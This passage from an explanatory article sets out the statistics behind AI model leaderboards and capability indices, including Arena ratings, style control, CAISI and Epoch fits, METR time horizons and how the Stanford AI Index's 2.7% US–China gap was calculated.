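These formulas assume that the Bradley–Terry model is right and that votes are independent. Chiang and colleagues used "sandwich" standard errors, which estimate the spread from the data and remain valid in large samples even when the model is only approximately right. Independence is harder to defend, because one person may vote many times on similar prompts. If so, the published interval is probably too narrow.

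### Rank intervals

Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval is above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Here is the calculation for the top four companies of March 2026, treated as the only competitors and with an assumed interval of ±5 points:

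| Company | Rating | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 1,498–1,508 | 1–3 |
| xAI | 1,495 | 1,490–1,500 | 1–3 |
| Google | 1,494 | 1,489–1,499 | 1–3 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 1,476–1,486 | 4 |

On these assumptions, OpenAI is fourth, but the ranks of the other three are uncertain. The range of possible ranks can be very wide for models in the middle of a list, where many have similar ratings. In Chiang and colleagues' analysis of 213,576 votes, GPT-4 Turbo was clearly first, while Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, could have been anywhere from 4th to 18th.

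Checking for overlap is a strict test for comparing only two models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead calculates an interval for the difference between two models and treats their order as settled if that interval excludes zero. If the errors in the table are independent, this interval is ±7 points (5 × √2). Anthropic's 8-point lead over xAI then passes this test, although the two companies' own intervals overlap.

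Ranking many models requires more caution than comparing two. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if all twenty were equally good, testing each pair separately at the 95% confidence level would still produce about nine or ten false differences. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) therefore corrects for the number of comparisons before counting how many models are above or below a given one. An analyst who decided beforehand to compare one US model with one Chinese model can use the uncorrected confidence interval for the difference, but one who searches the ranking for the most striking gap needs the correction.

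### The anchor, the links and the pool

Huang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena set the arbitrary zero of its scale by fixing Mixtral 8x7B's score at 1,114. Another model's score can change between tables from different dates because its estimated distance from Mixtral has changed, so gaps are safest to calculate between ratings from the same fit.

The votes also have to connect all the models. Suppose voters compare American models only with each other and Chinese models only with each other. Adding any number to all the Chinese ratings would fit the votes equally well, so the data would contain no information about the gap between the countries. If voters do compare models across the two groups but one side wins every vote, the gap still has no finite estimate, because a larger gap always fits the votes better. If the only link is one evenly matched pair with 100 votes, the gap between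 the groups has an interval of ±68 points, however many votes there are within each group.

Arena avoids this problem by pairing models from all developers. It also keeps using battles that involve models no longer on the list, because those battles still provide information about the remaining models.

If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true, adding a competitor would make the estimates of existing gaps more precise without shifting them systematically. Real preferences fit the model only approximately, and sometimes they are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Each rating is then a compromise across all of a model's opponents, and new opponents change it, as the votes on A and C did in the worked example. Arena gives more weight to battles between rarely shown pairs, so that a model's rating does not depend on how often the site shows it against each opponent.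 When LMArena improved this weighting in July 2025, it noted that the weighting makes the intervals wider. The weighting cannot correct for which models are in the pool.

The mix of prompts matters at least as much. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to Elo gaps of almost 600 points and about 23 points, though the first figure is very imprecise because it is based on only 30 prompts. If a site's users switch from asking about films to asking about programming, the site will report a growing gap between these two models even though neither has changed.

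Arena's change of May 2026 could have widened the gaps between models' scores. The added battles have harder prompts, which tend to separate models more, and no ties, which also widens the gaps. Arena expected scores to "shift slightly". A points gap from April 2026 is therefore not strictly comparable with one from June, even for the same two models.

The voters also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on fixed model versions from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

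This is reassuring for ratings, which depend on who wins. But if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a tie, pickier voters will still shrink the gaps between ratings. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. For a model that wins 60% of the decisive votes, that increase would shrink its lead from 59 points to 54, ignoring ordinary ties.

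### Removing a few votes

Huang and colleagues also tested how few of the most influential votes they would have to remove to change the leader, a kind of fragility that confidence intervals do not measure. They estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the votes that helped the leader most, and refitted the ratings to confirm the result.

In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough. GPT-4-1106-preview overtook GPT-4-0125-preview once the fit left out two of its losses, to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets of this kind have a large effect because the fit had predicted an easy win. The test worked on other sets of votes too:

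| Votes | Total | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change who is joint first, using intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

The last column counts any change in the group of models that share first place, including a new model joining it. MT-bench, where mostly graduate students judge answers to 80 prepared questions, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and more skilled judges may be the reason. MT-bench also compared only six models, so a wide gap at the top may explain part of the difference.

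Removing two of the 57,477 votes changes the top model mostly because the top two were almost exactly level. Both were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, so the change did not affect which company or country led. Basketball is nearly as fragile by this test, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changes the top team. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In the other arenas, the top model stayed first in every trial. Their study is a good reason to ignore a lead of a few points, but it does not show that a lead of 100 points is fragile.

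### Style control

People tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers, so a model can gain rating points through presentation. In August 2024 the site began to estimate this effect and subtract it, a method that LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The regression gets extra variables, or covariates, that describe how the two answers differ in style:

log-odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in headings) + …

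The fit estimates the strengths and the γ coefficients together from the votes. If long answers win more often than the models' strengths can explain, the length coefficient accounts for the excess, which lowers the ratings of models that write long answers.

LMSYS used four covariates: length, headings, bold text and lists. For each one, it divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020 = 0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33). LMSYS then normalised the results so that the coefficients could be compared.

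Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalised values have a standard deviation of one, making an answer one standard deviation longer multiplies its odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. That equals about 43 rating points, more than five times Anthropic's lead over xAI in March 2026.

Style control moved some models a long way:

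| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest (OpenAI) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini (xAI) | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 16 | 10 |

After the adjustment, OpenAI kept first place overall, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first on the harder prompts.

The adjustment can also overcorrect. LMSYS pointed out that when a model explains its reasoning step by step, its answers may be both longer and more accurate. The regression cannot fully separate the two, so it may attribute some of the effect of accuracy to length. LMSYS planned randomised trials to settle this. The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025, LMArena left style control out of its default ranking for search because style affected those votes differently.

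The same technique can adjust for other distortions. In battles that start from ordinary chats, Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a covariate for each. The data company Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists loading time as a covariate alongside length and formatting.

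The style-controlled rating is usually the better measure of a capability gap, since most people do not consider formatting part of capability. Calculating the gap both with and without style control is still worthwhile. Anyone can do this with the votes LMArena releases and Arena-Rank, a free package containing the code behind its leaderboards. If the two calculations produce different leaders, the votes alone do not establish which developer has the more capable model.

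## Building one scale from many benchmarks

An evaluator has to combine several benchmarks to measure which model solves more tasks, rather than which model's answers people prefer. The simplest method is to average the scores. Statistical models from educational testing are harder to explain, but they handle missing results better and make differences between scores easier to interpret.

### Averages

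Artificial Analysis ranks models by a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, each of which counts for a quarter. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for version 5.0.1 of the index:

| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
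| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Eight of the nine tests produce percentages. AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects, produces an Elo rating, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 25% and a rating of 1,400 becomes 45%. AA-Briefcase has a 15% weight in the index, so a lead of 400 Elo points adds 3 points. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000, the same lead would add 6 points.

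An overall score can hide very uneven abilities. Raschka's online gallery of language models lists Mistral Large 4 with scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, and an overall score of 26.0. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same overall score.

How two models compare can depend heavily on how their benchmark scores are averaged. In an invented example with three benchmarks, Model A scores 98% in maths, 70% in coding and 40% on puzzles, while Model B scores 97%, 55% and 52%.

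| Calculation | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 69.3 | 68.0 | A by 1.3 |
| Puzzles count double | 62.0 | 64.0 | B by 2.0 |
| A harder maths test, on which A scores 60% and B 45% | 56.7 | 50.7 | A by 6.0 |
| B has no puzzle result; average its other two | 69.3 | 76.0 | B by 6.7 |
| B has no puzzle result; count it as zero | 69.3 | 50.7 | A by 18.7 |
| B has no puzzle result; use only the tests both took | 84.0 | 76.0 | A by 8.0 |

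In the second row, changing one weight changes the leader. No statistical test can determine the right weights, because they depend on which abilities people think matter. The third row shows the effect of saturation. The original maths test made up a third of the average but was too easy to separate the models, so it hid most of A's lead. The last three rows concern the same missing result. Leaving it out of the average helps B, even though B is better than A at puzzles, because B's average no longer includes puzzles, the hardest test.

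Artificial Analysis mostly avoids the missing-data problem by running its tests on every model under the same conditions. This is expensive, and it becomes impractical over several years because old models score zero on new tests and nobody runs new models on old tests.

### CAISI's one-parameter model

Item response theory, or IRT, was developed for exams in which students answer different questions. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI uses its simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions:

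p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and p is the chance that the model solves the task. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a task in place of the second competitor. The model wins by solving the task, and capability and difficulty are measured on the same scale.

Suppose a test has ten easy tasks with δ = 0 and ten hard ones with δ = 2, and a model solves 12 of the 20. The fitted θ is the value at which the expected number of solved tasks is also 12. At θ = 1.5, the model is expected to solve about 8.2 easy tasks and 3.8 hard ones, which add up to 12. A second model that solves 16 gets θ = 2.7, and a third that solves 19 gets θ = 4.35. The second model solves four more tasks than the first and its θ is 1.2 units higher, while the third solves only three more than the second but its θ is almost 1.7 units higher. A model that solved all 20 would have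 no finite θ.

In practice the difficulties are also unknown, so the software estimates them from the same results. A task that few models solve gets a high δ. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for ratings from votes. In CAISI's May report, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, while in its July report on GLM-5.2, 400 points multiply them by ten. The two scales are nearly the same, because 200 points on the July scale multiply the odds by √10, or about 3.16. The May figure was probably rounded.

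In a one-parameter IRT model with complete results, θ depends only on the total score, so it doesn't matter which 12 tasks the first model solved. θ therefore ranks the models in the same order as an ordinary average with the same weights. IRT does change the spacing between them, and it provides a principled way to handle missing results.

The weights therefore matter as much as they do in an average. CAISI weighted its five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, has 489 problems, while OTIS-AIME 2025, a mathematics test, has 30. Without weights, SWE-Bench would have affected the fit much more than the mathematics tests. With CAISI's weights, one OTIS-AIME problem would have counted as much as eleven SWE-Bench problems if the fit had included only the nine benchmarks in CAISI's report.

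### The DeepSeek V4 Pro results

CAISI's fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older benchmarks that connect current models to earlier ones. CAISI reported nine of the benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models, all run at high reasoning settings:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% |
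| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
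| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| All | Fitted score, 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

CAISI has no ARC-AGI-2 result for GPT-5.4 mini, which it attributes to technical problems, and this creates the same difficulty as in the invented example. A plain average of the available results puts GPT-5.4 mini slightly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 72.8% to 72.1%. On the eight benchmarks with results for both models, DeepSeek's average rises to 75.4%. The fit accounts for the difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and puts DeepSeek 51 points ahead. If the errors of the two scores are independent, that difference has a margin of ±54 points, so the two models could still be equal.

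CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the fitted model to estimate its score on the full set. Such an estimate makes the table easier to read, but it adds no information beyond DeepSeek's results on the challenges it attempted.

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 14 percentage points in a plain average of the nine benchmarks, but by 20 if each domain counts equally. The gap grows because the three mathematics tests, on which the models are almost level, fall from a third of the total weight to a fifth. I don't think either choice is wrong, but readers should know which one an evaluator made.

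The 460-point gap in fitted scores also looks too large given the results in the table. It implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than twelve times DeepSeek's, yet its odds are only 4.5 times as high on PortBench and 1.5 times as high on SWE-Bench Verified. Much of this discrepancy comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. If DeepSeek solved 90% of the easy half of a benchmark and 1% of the hard half, it would score 45.5% overall. With 12.5 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 99% and 11%, or 55% overall, so its odds on the whole benchmark would be only about 1.5 times as high. A difference between task-level ratings therefore isn't directly comparable to a difference between benchmark scores.

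### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

CAISI needs the result of every task, which few developers publish. The ECI needs only a model's total score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues chose this approach so that they could include as many benchmarks as possible. Their model has one more parameter than CAISI's:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope is shallower for benchmarks whose tasks vary widely in difficulty.

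Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is an earlier version of the puzzles in CAISI's suite.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
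| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A lead of 5 ECI points, from 145 to 150, corresponds to a lead of 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. The larger lead on ARC-AGI doesn't mean a larger lead in capability.

#### Comparing models that took different tests

Ho and colleagues fitted one scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. The method works because some models have scores on more than one benchmark, which makes it possible to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty.

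Suppose two tests each have a slope of 1, and a linking model scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second. Those scores correspond to log-odds of 0 and −2, so the second test is 2 units harder. Model A took only the first test and scored 88%, which puts it 2 units above that test's difficulty. Model B took only the second test and scored 27%, which puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty and therefore 1 unit above the first's. A leads B by 1 unit, although they have no test in common.

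An error in the linking model's score would change this result. If that model had seen some of the first test's questions in training and scored 73% instead of 50%, the second test would appear 3 units harder, and B would appear level with A even though neither model's score had changed. With many linking models, one inaccurate score matters much less. This is a reason to check how many models link the tests that Chinese developers report to those that American developers report.

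Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer benchmark results. The current ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It also requires at least four of a model's scores to be between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about the model's position on the scale.

#### Anchors and intervals

The zero is arbitrary here too. So is the unit, because doubling every C and D while halving every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged. The evaluator therefore has to fix both. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, an old test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

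The original paper found the best values by least squares, which minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. A model's published score is the average of its plausible capability values, with an interval containing the middle 90% of them. CAISI publishes 95% intervals, which would be about a sixth narrower at Epoch AI's 90% level.

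The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and it assumes less noise when expected scores are near 0% or 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, they scatter by 6 around 90% and by 2 around 99%. Part of this noise comes from differences in how people run the tests, because the ECI combines Epoch AI's own evaluations with results from leaderboards and developers.

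GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no intervals because they are the anchors against which Epoch AI measures every other model. The other models' intervals include the uncertainty about the anchors and widen with distance from them. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, and almost 18 points wide for LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from 2023 that scores 96.

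The same data include the four models in CAISI's table, which allows a comparison of the two scales:

| Model | CAISI, 95% interval | ECI, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 (1232–1288) | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 (972–1026) | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 (772–828) | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 (703–795) | 149.3 (147.8–151.0) |

CAISI's scale and the ECI both rank GPT-5.5 first and Opus 4.6 second, with the other two models close together. But Opus 4.6 is 43% of the way from DeepSeek to GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and 61% of the way on the ECI. The agreement on order is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the two suites share some benchmarks.

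#### Scores that move

Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly when new results arrive, even if its own results have not changed, because the fit estimates everything together. These shifts can change the gap between models. In Epoch AI's earlier comparison of the United States and China, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. By September 2026 their scores were 153.1 and 146.5, and the gap had fallen from 9.4 points to 6.6. Both new scores are within the earlier intervals, but anyone who compared the old gap with one from a later fit could have mistaken the revision for Chinese progress. Past gaps should therefore be recalculated from the latest fit.

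CAISI's ratings have the same problem. Its July report on GLM-5.2 lists no abstract-reasoning benchmark, and abstract reasoning was one of the areas where DeepSeek had been furthest behind. Ratings from May and July are therefore not directly comparable unless CAISI has refitted both.

### Is capability one number?

Both methods assume that a single number describes how capable a model is. If that were exactly true, a stronger model would have better odds than a weaker one on every task, but CAISI's own table contains exceptions. Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet DeepSeek scored higher on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics tests. Given DeepSeek's 97% on OTIS-AIME, the ratings imply a score of about 99% for Opus 4.6, but it scored 92%. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but DeepSeek's lead on every mathematics test suggests that the two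 models have different strengths.

Ho and colleagues looked for such differences in their prediction errors. On SWE-Bench Verified, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted, and on GeoBench, which includes images, they did worse. Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues also cite a separate analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is roughly general capability, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

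A single number still predicts a model's scores quite well. Ho and colleagues' statistical model accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. That is good enough to separate models from different years, but less reliable for comparing two models released in the same month, which may differ as much in specialisation as in general capability.

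For the gap between countries, the choice of domains matters a great deal. Here is GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro when the benchmarks within each of CAISI's domains are averaged:

| Domain | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 39 |
| Abstract reasoning | 33 |
| Software | 20.5 |
| Natural sciences | 5.5 |
| Mathematics | 2 |

An evaluator interested mainly in science and mathematics could report near-parity, while one interested in cyberattacks would report a very large lead from the same data. CAISI's single score is a compromise between these results, determined by its use of equal weights.

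The practical remedy is to publish separate scales for individual domains as well. When CAISI fitted a second statistical model to cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 came out level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On the overall scale, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Epoch AI publishes separate ECI scores for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general score of 160. The separate scores are noisier because they use fewer benchmarks.

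### Equal discrimination and the ceiling

In IRT, a task's discrimination is how sharply success on it separates strong models from weak ones. CAISI's one-parameter model assumes that every task discriminates equally well, but real tasks do not. Good models may fail a question whose answer key is wrong while bad models pass it, and models can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. A two-parameter model would estimate each task's discrimination separately and give less weight to tasks that discriminate poorly. CAISI preferred the one-parameter model for its "simplicity and strong predictive performance". This is a reasonable defence with only 35 models, since it would be hard to estimate discrimination for each of many hundreds of tasks.

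FrontierScience may discriminate poorly between models. All four models scored between 72% and 79% on it, although their fitted scores are more than 500 points apart. Most of its questions may be either easy for all four models or too hard for any of them, or some questions or their automated grading may be unreliable. The one-parameter model can accommodate the first explanation but not the second. The two cannot be distinguished from the benchmark totals alone.

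Mathematics is a clearer problem, because all four models scored at least 90% on all three tests. The information a task provides about a model's capability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.038 when p is 96%, so it takes six or seven tasks of the second kind to provide as much information as one of the first. Mathematics still carried a fifth of the weight in CAISI's fit.

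When models score near a benchmark's maximum, a few slips or faulty questions can reverse their order. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. This doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is better at mathematics, because the test can no longer distinguish models that score this close to the maximum. The same two models were far apart on PortBench, where Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%.

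The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score close to zero on them. The estimate should improve once some models start to do well on them.

### Independent tasks

The standard IRT calculation treats a model's results on different tasks as independent after accounting for the model's capability and each task's difficulty. But the problems in SWE-Bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, and a model that knows one project well has an advantage on all of that project's problems. Similarly, ExploitBench, one of the cyber tests in the July report, has 41 vulnerabilities, all in the same browser engine.

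Related tasks make a fitted score less certain without changing it much. A standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. SWE-Bench Verified has about 41 problems per project. If ρ were only 0.05, its 489 problems would provide as much information as about 160 independent ones, and the correct interval would be 1.7 times as wide as one that assumes independence. CAISI's 460-point gap would still be clear with an interval that wide. The 51-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is too small to rank the two models, even before the correction.

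The ECI avoids treating each question as separate evidence, but it still treats each benchmark that way. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would count it roughly twice, even though the halves tested nothing new. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest fitting individual questions once enough developers release them. Until then, five variants of one coding test can pull the index towards coding even if nobody chose to give coding more weight.

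### METR's time horizon

A point on the scales described so far has no meaning outside its own scale. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures capability in human working time instead. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

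METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It runs each AI agent six times on each task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success from task length. If the curve passes through 80% at 30 minutes and 50% at 2 hours, the agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes and its 50% horizon is 2 hours. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, so the agent should succeed on 20% of 8-hour tasks.

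METR's method is close to CAISI's statistical model, except that it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it instead of inferring difficulty from the AI models' results. Each agent gets its own curve, so adding a new model does not change the older models' horizons. Time is also a ratio scale, so a 4-hour horizon is twice as long as a 2-hour one, but the model with the longer horizon is not necessarily twice as useful.

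The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the same tasks much faster. A 2-hour horizon also does not guarantee success on half of all 2-hour jobs. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is evidently only part of what makes a task hard for an AI. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the agents it tested did worse on messier work.

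The scale also has a ceiling. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. But when it added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The horizon can show that the strongest models are past a certain level, but not how far past it.

The larger problem for measuring the US–China gap is incomplete coverage of models. METR added DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November. Its updates up to May 2026 include no later Chinese model and no time horizon for GPT-5.5. In a separate preliminary evaluation of six DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable of autonomous work as frontier models from late 2024.

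An analyst can estimate the missing horizons from the ECI, with some risk of error. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons, and the line accounted for 85% of the variation. It gives a horizon of about 3 hours for GPT-5, compared with the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR measured. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, GPT-5.5's 9.4-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro would mean a horizon 3.7 times as long. But METR has measured so few Chinese models that the conversion is based mainly on American ones. If Chinese models do better on short benchmark questions than on long tasks, the conversion will understate the gap in horizons.

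## Reading a rating difference as a probability of winning

The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often one competitor will beat the other. The formula behind the Bradley–Terry fit gives these conversions:

| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 | 50.7% |
| 25 | 1.15 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 1.33 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 76.0% |
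| 300 | 5.62 | 84.9% |
| 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 | 99.0% |

For leads of up to about 100 points, the leader's expected win rate is roughly 50% plus one percentage point for every seven points of lead. In March 2026, 22 points separated the top four companies on Arena, so the first could expect to win about 53% of votes against the fourth.

On Arena, a lead of 100 points predicts that the higher-rated model will win 64% of votes, if the mix of prompts and voters matches the data used to compute the ratings. The win rate can be very different for particular kinds of prompt. A model could win 56% of votes overall by winning 56% on every topic, or by winning every vote on 12% of the prompts and half the votes on the rest. Arena reports sharper separations between models on its expert-level prompts, which are only 5.5% of all prompts. A company whose staff ask expert questions should therefore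 use the rating difference from that category.

A style-controlled rating difference gives the expected share of votes when the two models' answers are similar in length and formatting, but real answers often differ in both. In LMSYS's 2024 analysis, making an answer one standard deviation longer had the same effect as adding about 43 points to the model's rating. If a model with a style-controlled lead of 39 points also wrote answers that much longer than its rival's, it would win about 62% of votes instead of 56%.

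### The AI Index's 2.7%

Stanford HAI calculated its 2.7% from style-controlled Arena ratings. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, and 39/1,464 is 2.7%. Dividing by the leader's rating instead would give 2.6%. The same chapter uses both methods for the 49-point lead of closed models over open-weight ones, giving 3.4% in one place and 3.3% in another.

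The percentage depends far more on the rating scale's arbitrary zero than on the choice of divisor. If Arena lowered every rating by 1,000, all the predicted win rates would stay the same, but the US lead would become 39/464, or 8.4%. If Arena raised every rating by 1,000, the lead would be 1.6%. The same point lead also becomes a smaller percentage as ratings rise. OpenAI's top model had 1,322 points in early 2023, when a 39-point lead would have been 3.0%.

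Here are Stanford HAI's percentages for several gaps, with the win rates that the points predict:

| Comparison | Points | Stanford HAI's percentage | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open-weight, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed over open-weight, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| US over China, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 50.7% |
| US over China, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
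| Closed over open-weight, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |

News reports made the 2.7% harder to interpret by comparing it with figures in other units. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had collapsed to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points across major benchmarks in May 2023. The older figures are differences in test scores and the 2.7% is a percentage of an Arena rating, so they do not form a trend. Fortune (2026) gave Arena ratings for both dates. In May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000, so GPT-4 would be expected to win at least 85% of votes between the two.

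The US lead therefore shrank a great deal, with the US share of votes falling from at least 85% to about 56%. "Effectively closed" is a defensible description, since users would hardly notice the remaining lead in a few conversations. However, the lead was clearly larger in March 2026 than in February 2025, when the two countries' best models were almost exactly level.

### A model against a task

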